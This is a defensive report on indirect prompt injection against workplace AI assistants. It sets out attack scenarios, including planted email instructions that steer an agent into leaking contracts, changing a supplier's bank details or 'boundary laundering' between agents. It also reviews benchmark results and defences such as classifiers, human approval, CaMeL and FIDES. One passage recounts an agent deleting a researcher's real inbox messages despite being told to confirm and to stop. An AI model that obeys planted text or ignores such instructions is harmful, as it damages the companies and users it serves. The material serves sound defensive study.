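OpenAI's internal test showed a larger improvement. Indirect attacks succeeded 0.21 percent of the time against Astra, down from 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reduction of about 94 percent, compared with about 69 percent in Gray Swan's test. But OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated system it also used to train Astra. Gray Swan's test is stronger evidence because Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's methods better than those of other attackers.

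Closely related models can rank differently from one test to another. In OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests of three GPT-5.6 models, attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol did worst of the three in these tests, although it did best of them in Anthropic's comparison. TechRepublic says these percentages are not the probability of a breach at a real company.

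The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what such an agent encounters, attacks could still succeed about 2 percent of the time. The article also reports that OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

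Developers also keep replacing their tests, which makes it hard to track progress over several years. An older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios became too easy. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview only 0.1 percent of the time, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of that model's system card. OpenAI dropped its test of connectors, the one closest to what employees build, because recent models nearly always passed.

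Some models may have no published score from their developer. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks. An employee choosing between assistants may therefore have detailed results for one model and nothing comparable for another.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying?

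A single-try success rate can greatly understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. In late 2025, Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one try, 33.6 percent within ten tries, and 63 percent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

If every try had the same chance of success, *p*, and did not depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be

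1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 38 percent in ten tries and 99 percent in a hundred. The reported figure is fairly close to this for ten tries but 36 percentage points lower for a hundred.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose the attacks could never work in 37 percent of the scenarios and had a 7.5 percent chance per try in the other 63 percent. The average success rate for one try would still be 4.7 percent. After a hundred tries, attackers would have succeeded in practically all the vulnerable scenarios, or about 63 percent of the total.

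| Number of tries | Same chance in every scenario | Only 63% of scenarios vulnerable | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The two groups are a simplification, since real scenarios probably range from very easy to nearly impossible to attack. The group sizes were chosen to match the results for one and a hundred tries, but they nearly match the result for ten as well. The attacks may also have resembled one another, in which case a model that resisted the first fifty would probably resist the next fifty too.

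Attack success rates for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely by setting. In a restricted programming environment, attacks failed in all 200 tries, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through the screen, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6 percent within 200 tries. With safeguards on, 57.1 percent still succeeded within 200 tries.

The builder of the supplier-inbox assistant therefore can't treat an average as her own risk. In the simplified example, an attacker with ten tries would have no chance of succeeding in one group of scenarios and a 54 percent chance in the other. Her assistant is a single scenario, and she can't tell from the published average which group it resembles.

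An attacker could send the supplier inbox a hundred emails, but would learn little from the failures unless the assistant replied. Sending one email each to many companies may be easier. If 10,000 companies had equally vulnerable assistants, a success rate of 0.2 percent would mean 20 successful attacks. This assumes the emails are as good as the benchmark's attacks and suit each company's tools, which is unlikely for a mass mailing.

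### How serious is the threat?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt the more alarming accounts, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection, and they usually publish the attacks that worked without saying how many failed. In *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, Office 365 IT Pros says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. It makes an exception for Zenity's attack on the customer-service replica because Microsoft took the finding seriously. It still argues that stopping employees from building agents would be an overreaction, and suggests limiting who can build them and reviewing agents before they are published.

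The tests also give attackers advantages they would not have against a real company, such as knowing which tools an assistant has. But the fixed sets of attacks in the system cards favour the model, because they were not adapted to it as a determined attacker's would be. The tests of attention gates by Shilov and colleagues showed how much difference such adaptation can make.

The sceptics' strongest point is that little harm has been confirmed, years after researchers first demonstrated indirect injection. Google's explanation is that attackers have considered the method exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out the malicious action reliably. Google expects this to change because assistants can now do more and criminals are using AI to automate their own work. This is a forecast from a company that sells security products, but its point about more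 capable assistants fits the growth in what employees can connect to them.

Those who take the threat more seriously reply that successful attacks are hard to spot, even in the logs. Office 365 IT Pros compares finding a single stolen batch of customer records in Copilot's logs to looking for a needle in a haystack. Web scans don't cover private mailboxes, where the attacks most relevant to companies would arrive.

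This argument is stronger for leaks than for stolen payments. A company may never learn that an assistant has sent out a contract, since the original is still in its folder. But if an assistant changes Hartwell Paper's bank details, Hartwell will eventually complain that its invoice is unpaid. Even then, an investigator who found a forged invoice might record the case as ordinary payment fraud without checking whether the clerk or the assistant had accepted it.

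The known number of victims may be too low because of under-reporting, but that isn't evidence that the true number is large. The available evidence best supports the view that attempts are real and probably increasing, while how often they lead to successful crimes is unknown. Companies that filter business email could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how many messages they check and how many contain planted instructions.

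## How far do filters, better-trained models and human approval help?

Some defences against planted instructions are built into the products employees use, and others have to be switched on. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) divides defences into two types. A *probabilistic* defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but can miss some. A *deterministic* defence rules out a particular attack by design, whatever the model does.

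Four of the five defences in the table are probabilistic. Human approval is partly deterministic, because software can guarantee that an action waits for a person but not that the person decides correctly.

| Defence | When it acts | Who can switch it on |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the instructions | While the model reads | The builder |
| Cleaning or marking outside text | Before the model reads | The vendor, or a programmer building on its models |
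| Injection classifier | Before the model reads, or before a tool call runs | The vendor; an administrator can sometimes add another |
| Training to rank instructions by source | During the model's development | Only the model's developer |
| Human approval | Before a tool call runs | The builder, where the product offers it |

### A warning in the builder's instructions

The builder of the supplier-inbox assistant can tell it to treat emails and attachments as information and to ignore any orders in them. This takes a minute and needs nobody's permission. Vendors add similar warnings that users don't see. Google places reminders around the content Gemini processes, telling it to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions, according to the company's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Microsoft says well-designed standing instructions reduce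 the likelihood of injection, but it classes them as probabilistic, meaning they may not stop every attack.

A warning works only if the model applies it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks aimed at extracting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary software to check each answer before delivery, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Software can easily detect a known password but would have more trouble with a paraphrased contract. This check also would not stop a false answer or an unwanted change to a record.

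An agent can fail to follow an instruction even when no attacker is involved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Such instructions are worth including because they are easy to write, but they are a poor reason to trust an assistant with payment records.

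### Cleaning or marking outside text

Cleaning a document removes suspicious passages before the model reads it. *MINE* (2026) does this without retraining the model. In its developers' tests, Llama-3.1-70B answered questions about documents while an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked tried to get past it. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on one set of documents and 23.2 percent on a set of longer ones. The model's answers were also less accurate on the longer set, falling from 85 percent to 65 percent. They were still more accurate with *MINE* than with the other defences compared, but a long contract would be harder for it to handle than a one-page invoice.

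Marking leaves outside text in place and labels it as untrusted. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode all of it in a form the model can decode. The model also gets an instruction not to obey anything marked this way. These three methods differ in how well they protect against injection and how much they interfere with the task.

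Microsoft lets software developers switch on Spotlighting for documents, emails and web pages in its Azure AI Foundry platform. An employee who builds an assistant or automation by filling in forms depends on whatever marking the vendor has added.

Spotlighting can reduce the success rate of a standard set of attacks to about 1 percent. However, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attacks adapted to Spotlighting succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

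### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier is a separate model trained on examples of attacks. It estimates how likely a text is to be an attack, and the platform blocks or removes anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Microsoft calls its classifier Prompt Shields and keeps updating it with new attack techniques. Google's classifiers examine emails and files before Gemini uses them. Gemini ignores any material that looks malicious and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if all of it looks malicious. It can then show a notice that it has blocked something, which may be one of the few signs of an attack a user ever sees, but there is no notice if the classifier misses the attack.

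Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations and retrains its classifiers on them. Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company simulates attacks with and without each improvement to measure its effect. But Gavish gives no success rates, so customers can't tell how much the improvements help.

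Some classifiers examine what the assistant is about to do instead of what it has read. Copilot Studio blocks suspected injections by default, and since September 2025 administrators have been able to add a second check, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported. With this check on, Copilot Studio sends the proposed action, its values and the recent conversation to a security service before each tool call, and the service can block the call.

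The service has one second to reply. If it doesn't, the action goes ahead by default, though administrators can block it instead, according to Microsoft's documentation. The feature is listed there as a preview and doesn't cover "classic" agents, which don't let the model choose the steps.

A builder cannot set up this check herself. Microsoft's *Enable Defender real-time agent protection during runtime* says security administrators and platform administrators must coordinate to do it. They may not know which agents need it, since employees can publish agents without a central review.

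The best recent figures come from programming tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company Anthropic hired, tried 72 indirect attacks ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83 percent succeeded when an automated reviewer checked the model's actions, a reduction of about 69 percent.

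With Anthropic's classifier, no attack succeeded against three Claude models. But only 0.09 percent had succeeded without it, which would be two attempts out of 2,160 if each model faced the full set. That drop is too small to show much about what the classifier adds. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either company's reviewer.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* warns that classifiers may also occasionally block legitimate actions. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains a planted instruction and the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary email in 1,000. The company would see about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Raising the threshold for flagging an email would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

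### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers also train models to prioritize the builder's instructions and the user's request over anything in a document or tool result. Google DeepMind built a system that automatically attacks Gemini 2.5, a method called automated red-teaming. SecurityWeek reports that DeepMind then trained Gemini on realistic scenarios containing those attacks, so that the model learned to ignore the planted instruction and complete the user's task.

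This training probably explains much of the improvement in developers' published scores. Some recent Gemini and Claude models now fail less than 1 percent of the time when researchers reuse attacks from Gray Swan's public competition, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether such low failure rates meant that prompt injection was solved.

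The researchers built 100 scenarios in which the planted instruction was harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the assistant to record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. A model might refuse to send out passwords because the request looks like theft, regardless of who made it. To refuse a harmless request, it has to detect that the instruction came from a source with no authority.

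A sufficiently capable automated attacker could still reliably make models follow injected instructions, even models that had seemed robust in public tests. Resistance fell significantly in every model tested as the attacker became more capable. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, had very low resistance even though they do well on tests of general ability.

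The researchers switched off the safeguards that sit outside the Gemini model, and their attacker could see the result of each attempt. A criminal who emails a supplier inbox has neither advantage. But the test used harmless requests, which makes the result more relevant to offices, because a request to change a supplier's contact address also looks harmless.

If the product a builder uses offers a choice of models, she can pick one with good published results on resisting prompt injection. A high score for general ability doesn't mean a model resists these attacks well.

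### Why a low error rate on a fixed test says little

A fixed test measures how well a defence handles existing attacks. Suppose a filter stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks. Its error rate is 1 percent, but an attacker can use one of the ten that got through, or reword a blocked one until it passes, and then send it to every company that uses the same filter. He can also practise in private by setting up his own copy of the product, as Zenity did.

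Developers may improve a filter using the same kinds of attacks that later appear in the test, which raises its score without making new attacks harder. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that scores 10 percent better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adapting attacker to evade. It also argues that defences are more promising when they rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

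Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 published defences they examined, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Research from 2026 mostly confirms this but also shows that attacks have become harder. Kurakin and colleagues write that fixed attacks stopped working on the best models by mid-2025 and that human attackers were succeeding less and less often by autumn 2026. The one openly available adaptive attack they could reproduce rarely succeeded, even on previous-generation models, and only a much stronger attacker got through. Shilov and colleagues' attention gates also held up fairly well against attackers trained to beat them.

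A company can expect current defences to stop copied attacks and most clumsy ones. To judge whether a vendor's figures apply to a determined criminal, it should ask who attacked the defence in testing, whether they knew how it worked and how many tries they had.

### Asking a person to approve actions

When human approval is required, the platform holds a tool call until someone approves it. Ordinary software enforces the pause, so a planted instruction cannot make the model skip it.

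The builder can often choose which actions need approval. Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM570434* (2026) describes a switch for each tool in Copilot Studio, with a choice between approving once, approving for the whole session and denying. The feature was still listed as in development in September. Glean, which sells a workplace assistant, requires confirmation by default for every connector action that writes data, but users can turn this off for each application, according to its *Human in the loop experience for tools*. Approving for a whole session, or turning confirmation off, also lets through any later action that an attacker requests.

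#### What the request has to show

A request for approval helps only if it lets the person see what is wrong. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three events before deleting them. Workato's *User confirmation* describes a no-code product that shows the action and the values the model has filled in. For an email, the request should show the recipient and the data being sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action can be undone.

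A reviewer who sees these details can still miss an attack that takes several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer also needs to know what the file contains and where its contents came from.

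Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
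| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than anyone would see at work, so real reviewers would probably be less alert.

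The explanation on the screen must come from the platform's own records, because a planted instruction can shape anything the model writes. For a change to Hartwell Paper's bank details, the supplier inbox could display:

> Change Hartwell Paper's account from one ending 2096 to one ending 7731. The new number comes from an attachment emailed by an outside sender. No employee requested this change.

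An approval prompt that read "Update supplier record?" would describe the same action but give the clerk no reason to phone Hartwell. Even the more informative prompt depends on accurate tracking, and the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply such information missed about 11 percent of violations in a separate test.

#### What happens after the fiftieth request

People get used to approval requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve 97 percent of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read plans more closely than individual requests.

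Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing approval requests with its classifier. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without habituation. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

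Some people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. It attributes this to frequent requests that tell people too little, such as a command with no explanation of its effect.

Yan's study of people outside the software industry is better evidence than Anthropic's test in one respect, because its tasks resembled office work. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Those who were asked to approve every action approved 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The study had no attacker, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

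Yan also tested letting people set rules in advance, which would spare them repeated questions. Participants chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask." They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups weren't fully randomized, but the result gives little reason to expect employees to protect themselves by writing their own rules.

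#### Rare actions and busy automations

Approval works best for actions that are rare and serious. A supplier may change its bank account once in several years, so a clerk has time to phone the supplier before approving the change.

If the assistant instead asked a clerk to approve each of 300 emails a day, the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' study would take up about two and three-quarter hours of the clerk's day. The ordinary approval request would take nearly an hour and a half but catch fewer attacks. By the afternoon, the clerk would be far past the point where Anthropic's testers had mostly stopped refusing requests.

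Requiring human approval also conflicts with the reason for automating a task. Reshmee's *Copilot Studio Autonomous Agents* describes an agent that was supposed to open a support ticket whenever an email arrived and reply with the ticket number. It stopped at "Waiting for user" and did neither. A builder whose automation stalls like this will be tempted to remove the approval step.

### Can attacks become rare enough to tolerate?

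None of the large vendors claims to have eliminated prompt injection. Gavish writes that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Microsoft says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections." Anthropic says its classifier "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

The vendors disagree more about how far they can rely on making attacks rare. Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing in October 2026 that automated review would become the default in most of its apps for individuals and teams. It argues that a classifier only has to do better than the people it replaces, and in Anthropic's tests the classifier did. Companies already accept spam filters that miss some messages and clerks who fall for some frauds. If successful attacks are rare and the damage costs little to repair, a useful assistant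 may be worth the remaining risk.

Critics answer that a success rate holds only for the attackers who took part in the test. Kurakin and colleagues found that the same models became less resistant as the attacker improved, which supports the critics' point, and criminals will have access to better AI systems too. Willison also rejects Google's advice that developers keep an unambiguous distinction between trusted instructions and outside text, because such a separation "is not possible." Like the NCSC, he concludes that it is safer to limit what a manipulated assistant can do.

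The two positions are easier to reconcile for a particular assistant than in general. A false summary does little harm if a clerk checks it against the invoice, so a low attack success rate may be good enough. But one wrong change to a bank account can cost more than the assistant saves in a year. No published attack success rate is low enough, or well enough established against capable attackers, to justify leaving that decision to the model.

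Limits on access also need testing. A tool called Progent checks an agent's actions against permission rules outside the model, but a language model can update those rules during the work, so the defence is still partly probabilistic. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Progent's developers attacked the updating step, assuming a user who approves every change, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent.

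## How can an assistant be built so that a successful attack does little harm?

The damage from a planted instruction depends on what the assistant can reach when it obeys. A builder who assumes that this will happen one day can estimate the damage by imagining that the attacker writes every tool call himself. Unless the platform itself has a flaw, the instruction can do no more than the attacker could with the assistant's tools, accounts and outputs. A better filter makes such misuse less likely, but only changing the assistant's access makes it impossible.

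### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a short test for such designs. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by editing a record, or communicate externally.

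A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run by itself. It needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's mail and writes replies. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this. Without A, Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real data, which makes it useless as an email assistant. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft.

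Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule flags an assistant that reads strangers' invoices and edits payment records but sends nothing out, because payment records are a sensitive system and editing them changes state.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any combination of two properties "safe." He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can't touch "any systems that matter." Meta changed the label to "lower risk."

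Ayzenberg's reply means that a builder must decide which systems matter before applying the rule. Even a team chat matters if clerks pay invoices from the summaries posted there. Meta also says that the rule does not cover less serious results, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. In accounts payable, though, a false bank account number in an answer could be the most expensive result.

The rule is still a good first check because it takes a minute and requires no technical knowledge. But it covers only one agent at a time, so two automations that each pass can still be dangerous together when one writes to a table the other reads.

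### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to let a model read untrusted text but give it no way to act. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees the untrusted text.

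The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a *variable*, a named container that it can pass along without reading the contents. For example, the privileged model can have the software display "email summary 1" without reading the summary. A planted instruction can make the summary false, but it can't make the privileged model call a tool.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

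### CaMeL step by step

The same researchers designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning," to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
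2. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that carries out the program, fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. Each value has tags, called *capabilities*, that show its sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the address isn't one of them, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

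A planted instruction in the email can change the address in step 3, but it can't add another action, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the email. The policy in step 5 deals with the changed address.

#### Results and cost

The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack. CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. Papers differ on how much this kind of defence reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type reduce task completion by up to 30 percent.

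*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the completion rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

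In a version of AgentDojo adapted to several agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, and the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might. For the best models, the stronger argument for CaMeL is therefore its design, which doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

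The design also explains many of the failed tasks. The privileged model has to plan without seeing the data, so it needs a description of the form each tool's results will take. It also can't plan for a request such as "do whatever this email asks," because the email determines the steps.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that prompt injection is not fully solved. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users may approve requests carelessly if they see too many. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he finds it hard to think through such policies himself, so an accounts clerk can't be expected to do better.

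### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent adjust its plan as it works. Software attaches two labels to every piece of data. One shows whether the data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted too. The other lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

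{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Once the planning model reads untrusted text, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model can't see. The planning model can query an isolated model about the text and restrict the form of the answer.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, but free text has no such limit. One bit is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy could let the agent act on a "yes" drawn from a stranger's email, although an attacker could still make that answer false.

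The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table's attack counts leave out cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored, and its completion rates are averages across the four environments.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent without policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Plain agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
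| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a plain agent under the same policies. With o1, a stronger model, the lead was 16 points. But FIDES with GPT-4o completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

Completion of the banking tasks fell from 98.8 to 52.5 percent. Many of these tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. Accounts payable has the same difficulty. An invoice is an outsider's request for money, so the "untrusted" label alone isn't enough to tell a bill the company owes from a forged one.

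The argument for the restricted answers is reasonable, but this experiment did not test it, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need restricted answers.

### What the research of 2026 adds

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these overstate the drawbacks of secure designs. Companies often have someone approve an ordinary agent's important actions, so the researchers also counted approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19.

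The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but knows the policies and tries to plan around them. It completed 59 percent of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50 percent for FIDES and 24 percent for the plain agent.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for an email as a whole. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten, but a mistaken answer covers all ten. The researchers assume that people would stop harmful actions, which Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often failed to do.

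Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different weakness in a system they built, in which a main agent could call on one agent to search a database and another to send messages. They applied CaMeL to all three agents but set no policies on individual actions. When a user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, an instruction planted in the database made it also email the summary to an outside address.

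The database agent and the main agent both treated the database text as untrusted. But the main agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as coming from its user. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. It stopped every attack in the test, but completion of the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. No-code automations can have the same weakness when one reads a table that another has filled from incoming email. Whoever builds the automation that reads the table should treat every value in it as coming from the email's sender.

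### What a no-code builder can copy

An employee can't add CaMeL's interpreter or FIDES's labels to a product that lacks them, but she can copy some of their principles if her workflow tool lets her fix the steps in advance and use a model that has no access to tools.

| Research design | No-code version | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is complete before the model reads outside text | A fixed workflow | The builder has to foresee every case |
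| A quarantined model | A model step without tools, web search or memory | The model can still give a false answer |
| Restricted answers | Fixed fields checked by ordinary software | A false value can have the right format |
| Source labels | A column showing where each value came from | Colleagues can copy a value without its source |
| Policies on actions | Fixed recipients and conditions before each action | The builder has to write a rule for each action |

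When the model is supposed to return only an amount and a date, the workflow has to reject any answer that doesn't fit those fields. A planted instruction can make the model return something else, even if it was told not to.

This gives up much of what makes agents attractive. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by 11 researchers that recommends a similar tradeoff, using designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction matters little for sorting invoices, which follows much the same steps every time, but it matters a lot for an assistant that is supposed to handle whatever arrives.

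### The supplier inbox, redesigned

The builder can replace the supplier-inbox agent with a fixed workflow:

1. **Accept only known senders.** The workflow starts only for addresses on the supplier list, in line with Zenity Labs' advice to name the exact senders. The company's mail system also has to check that the sender's address is genuine. Mail from new suppliers waits for a clerk.
2. **Look up the supplier without the model.** Ordinary software finds the supplier by the sender's address. It uses a dedicated account that can read the supplier list and purchase orders but can't edit them or open the contracts folder. Someone in IT has to create this account.
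3. **Let the model fill in fixed fields.** The model reads the email and the invoice, and returns the invoice number, amount, due date and account number. It has no tools and can't visit the supplier's website, so a clerk has to check any change of address.
4. **Check the fields.** The software accepts only a number as the amount and a real date as the due date. An invoice number can have up to 20 letters, digits and hyphens, which leaves no room for a link or a long message. Unusual invoices go to a clerk.
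5. **Compare the invoice with company records.** The software compares the amount with the purchase order and the account number with the supplier's record. Any payment uses the account on record, whatever the invoice says.
6. **Post a fixed message.** The software puts the checked values into a template and posts it to the team chat. It doesn't reply to suppliers, so a clerk has to answer their questions.
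7. **Confirm bank changes by phone.** If the account numbers differ, a clerk calls the supplier on a number the company already had. She changes the record herself, which can delay the payment.

The model can also fill in a yes-or-no field for whether the email contains a request that a person should read. This helps with a genuine note about a new order number, but an attacker could make the model answer "no."

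The next table compares this workflow with an assistant that could open the contracts folder, reply to emails and edit supplier records.

| Attacker's aim | Before | After | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a contract | The assistant emails it to the attacker | The workflow can't open contracts or send email | Theft through another assistant |
| Replace a supplier's bank details | The assistant edits the record | The workflow can't edit records | A clerk skips the phone call |
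| Get a false account into the summary | A clerk may pay it | The payment uses the account on record | A false alarm, or a missed warning about a genuine change |
| Show the team a phishing link | The link appears in the summary | The fields reject it | A clerk opens the original email |
| Give a false amount | The summary repeats it | The software compares it with the purchase order | A false amount on a bill without a purchase order |
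| Delay a payment | The assistant leaves the invoice out | The model can still give a false due date | A late payment |

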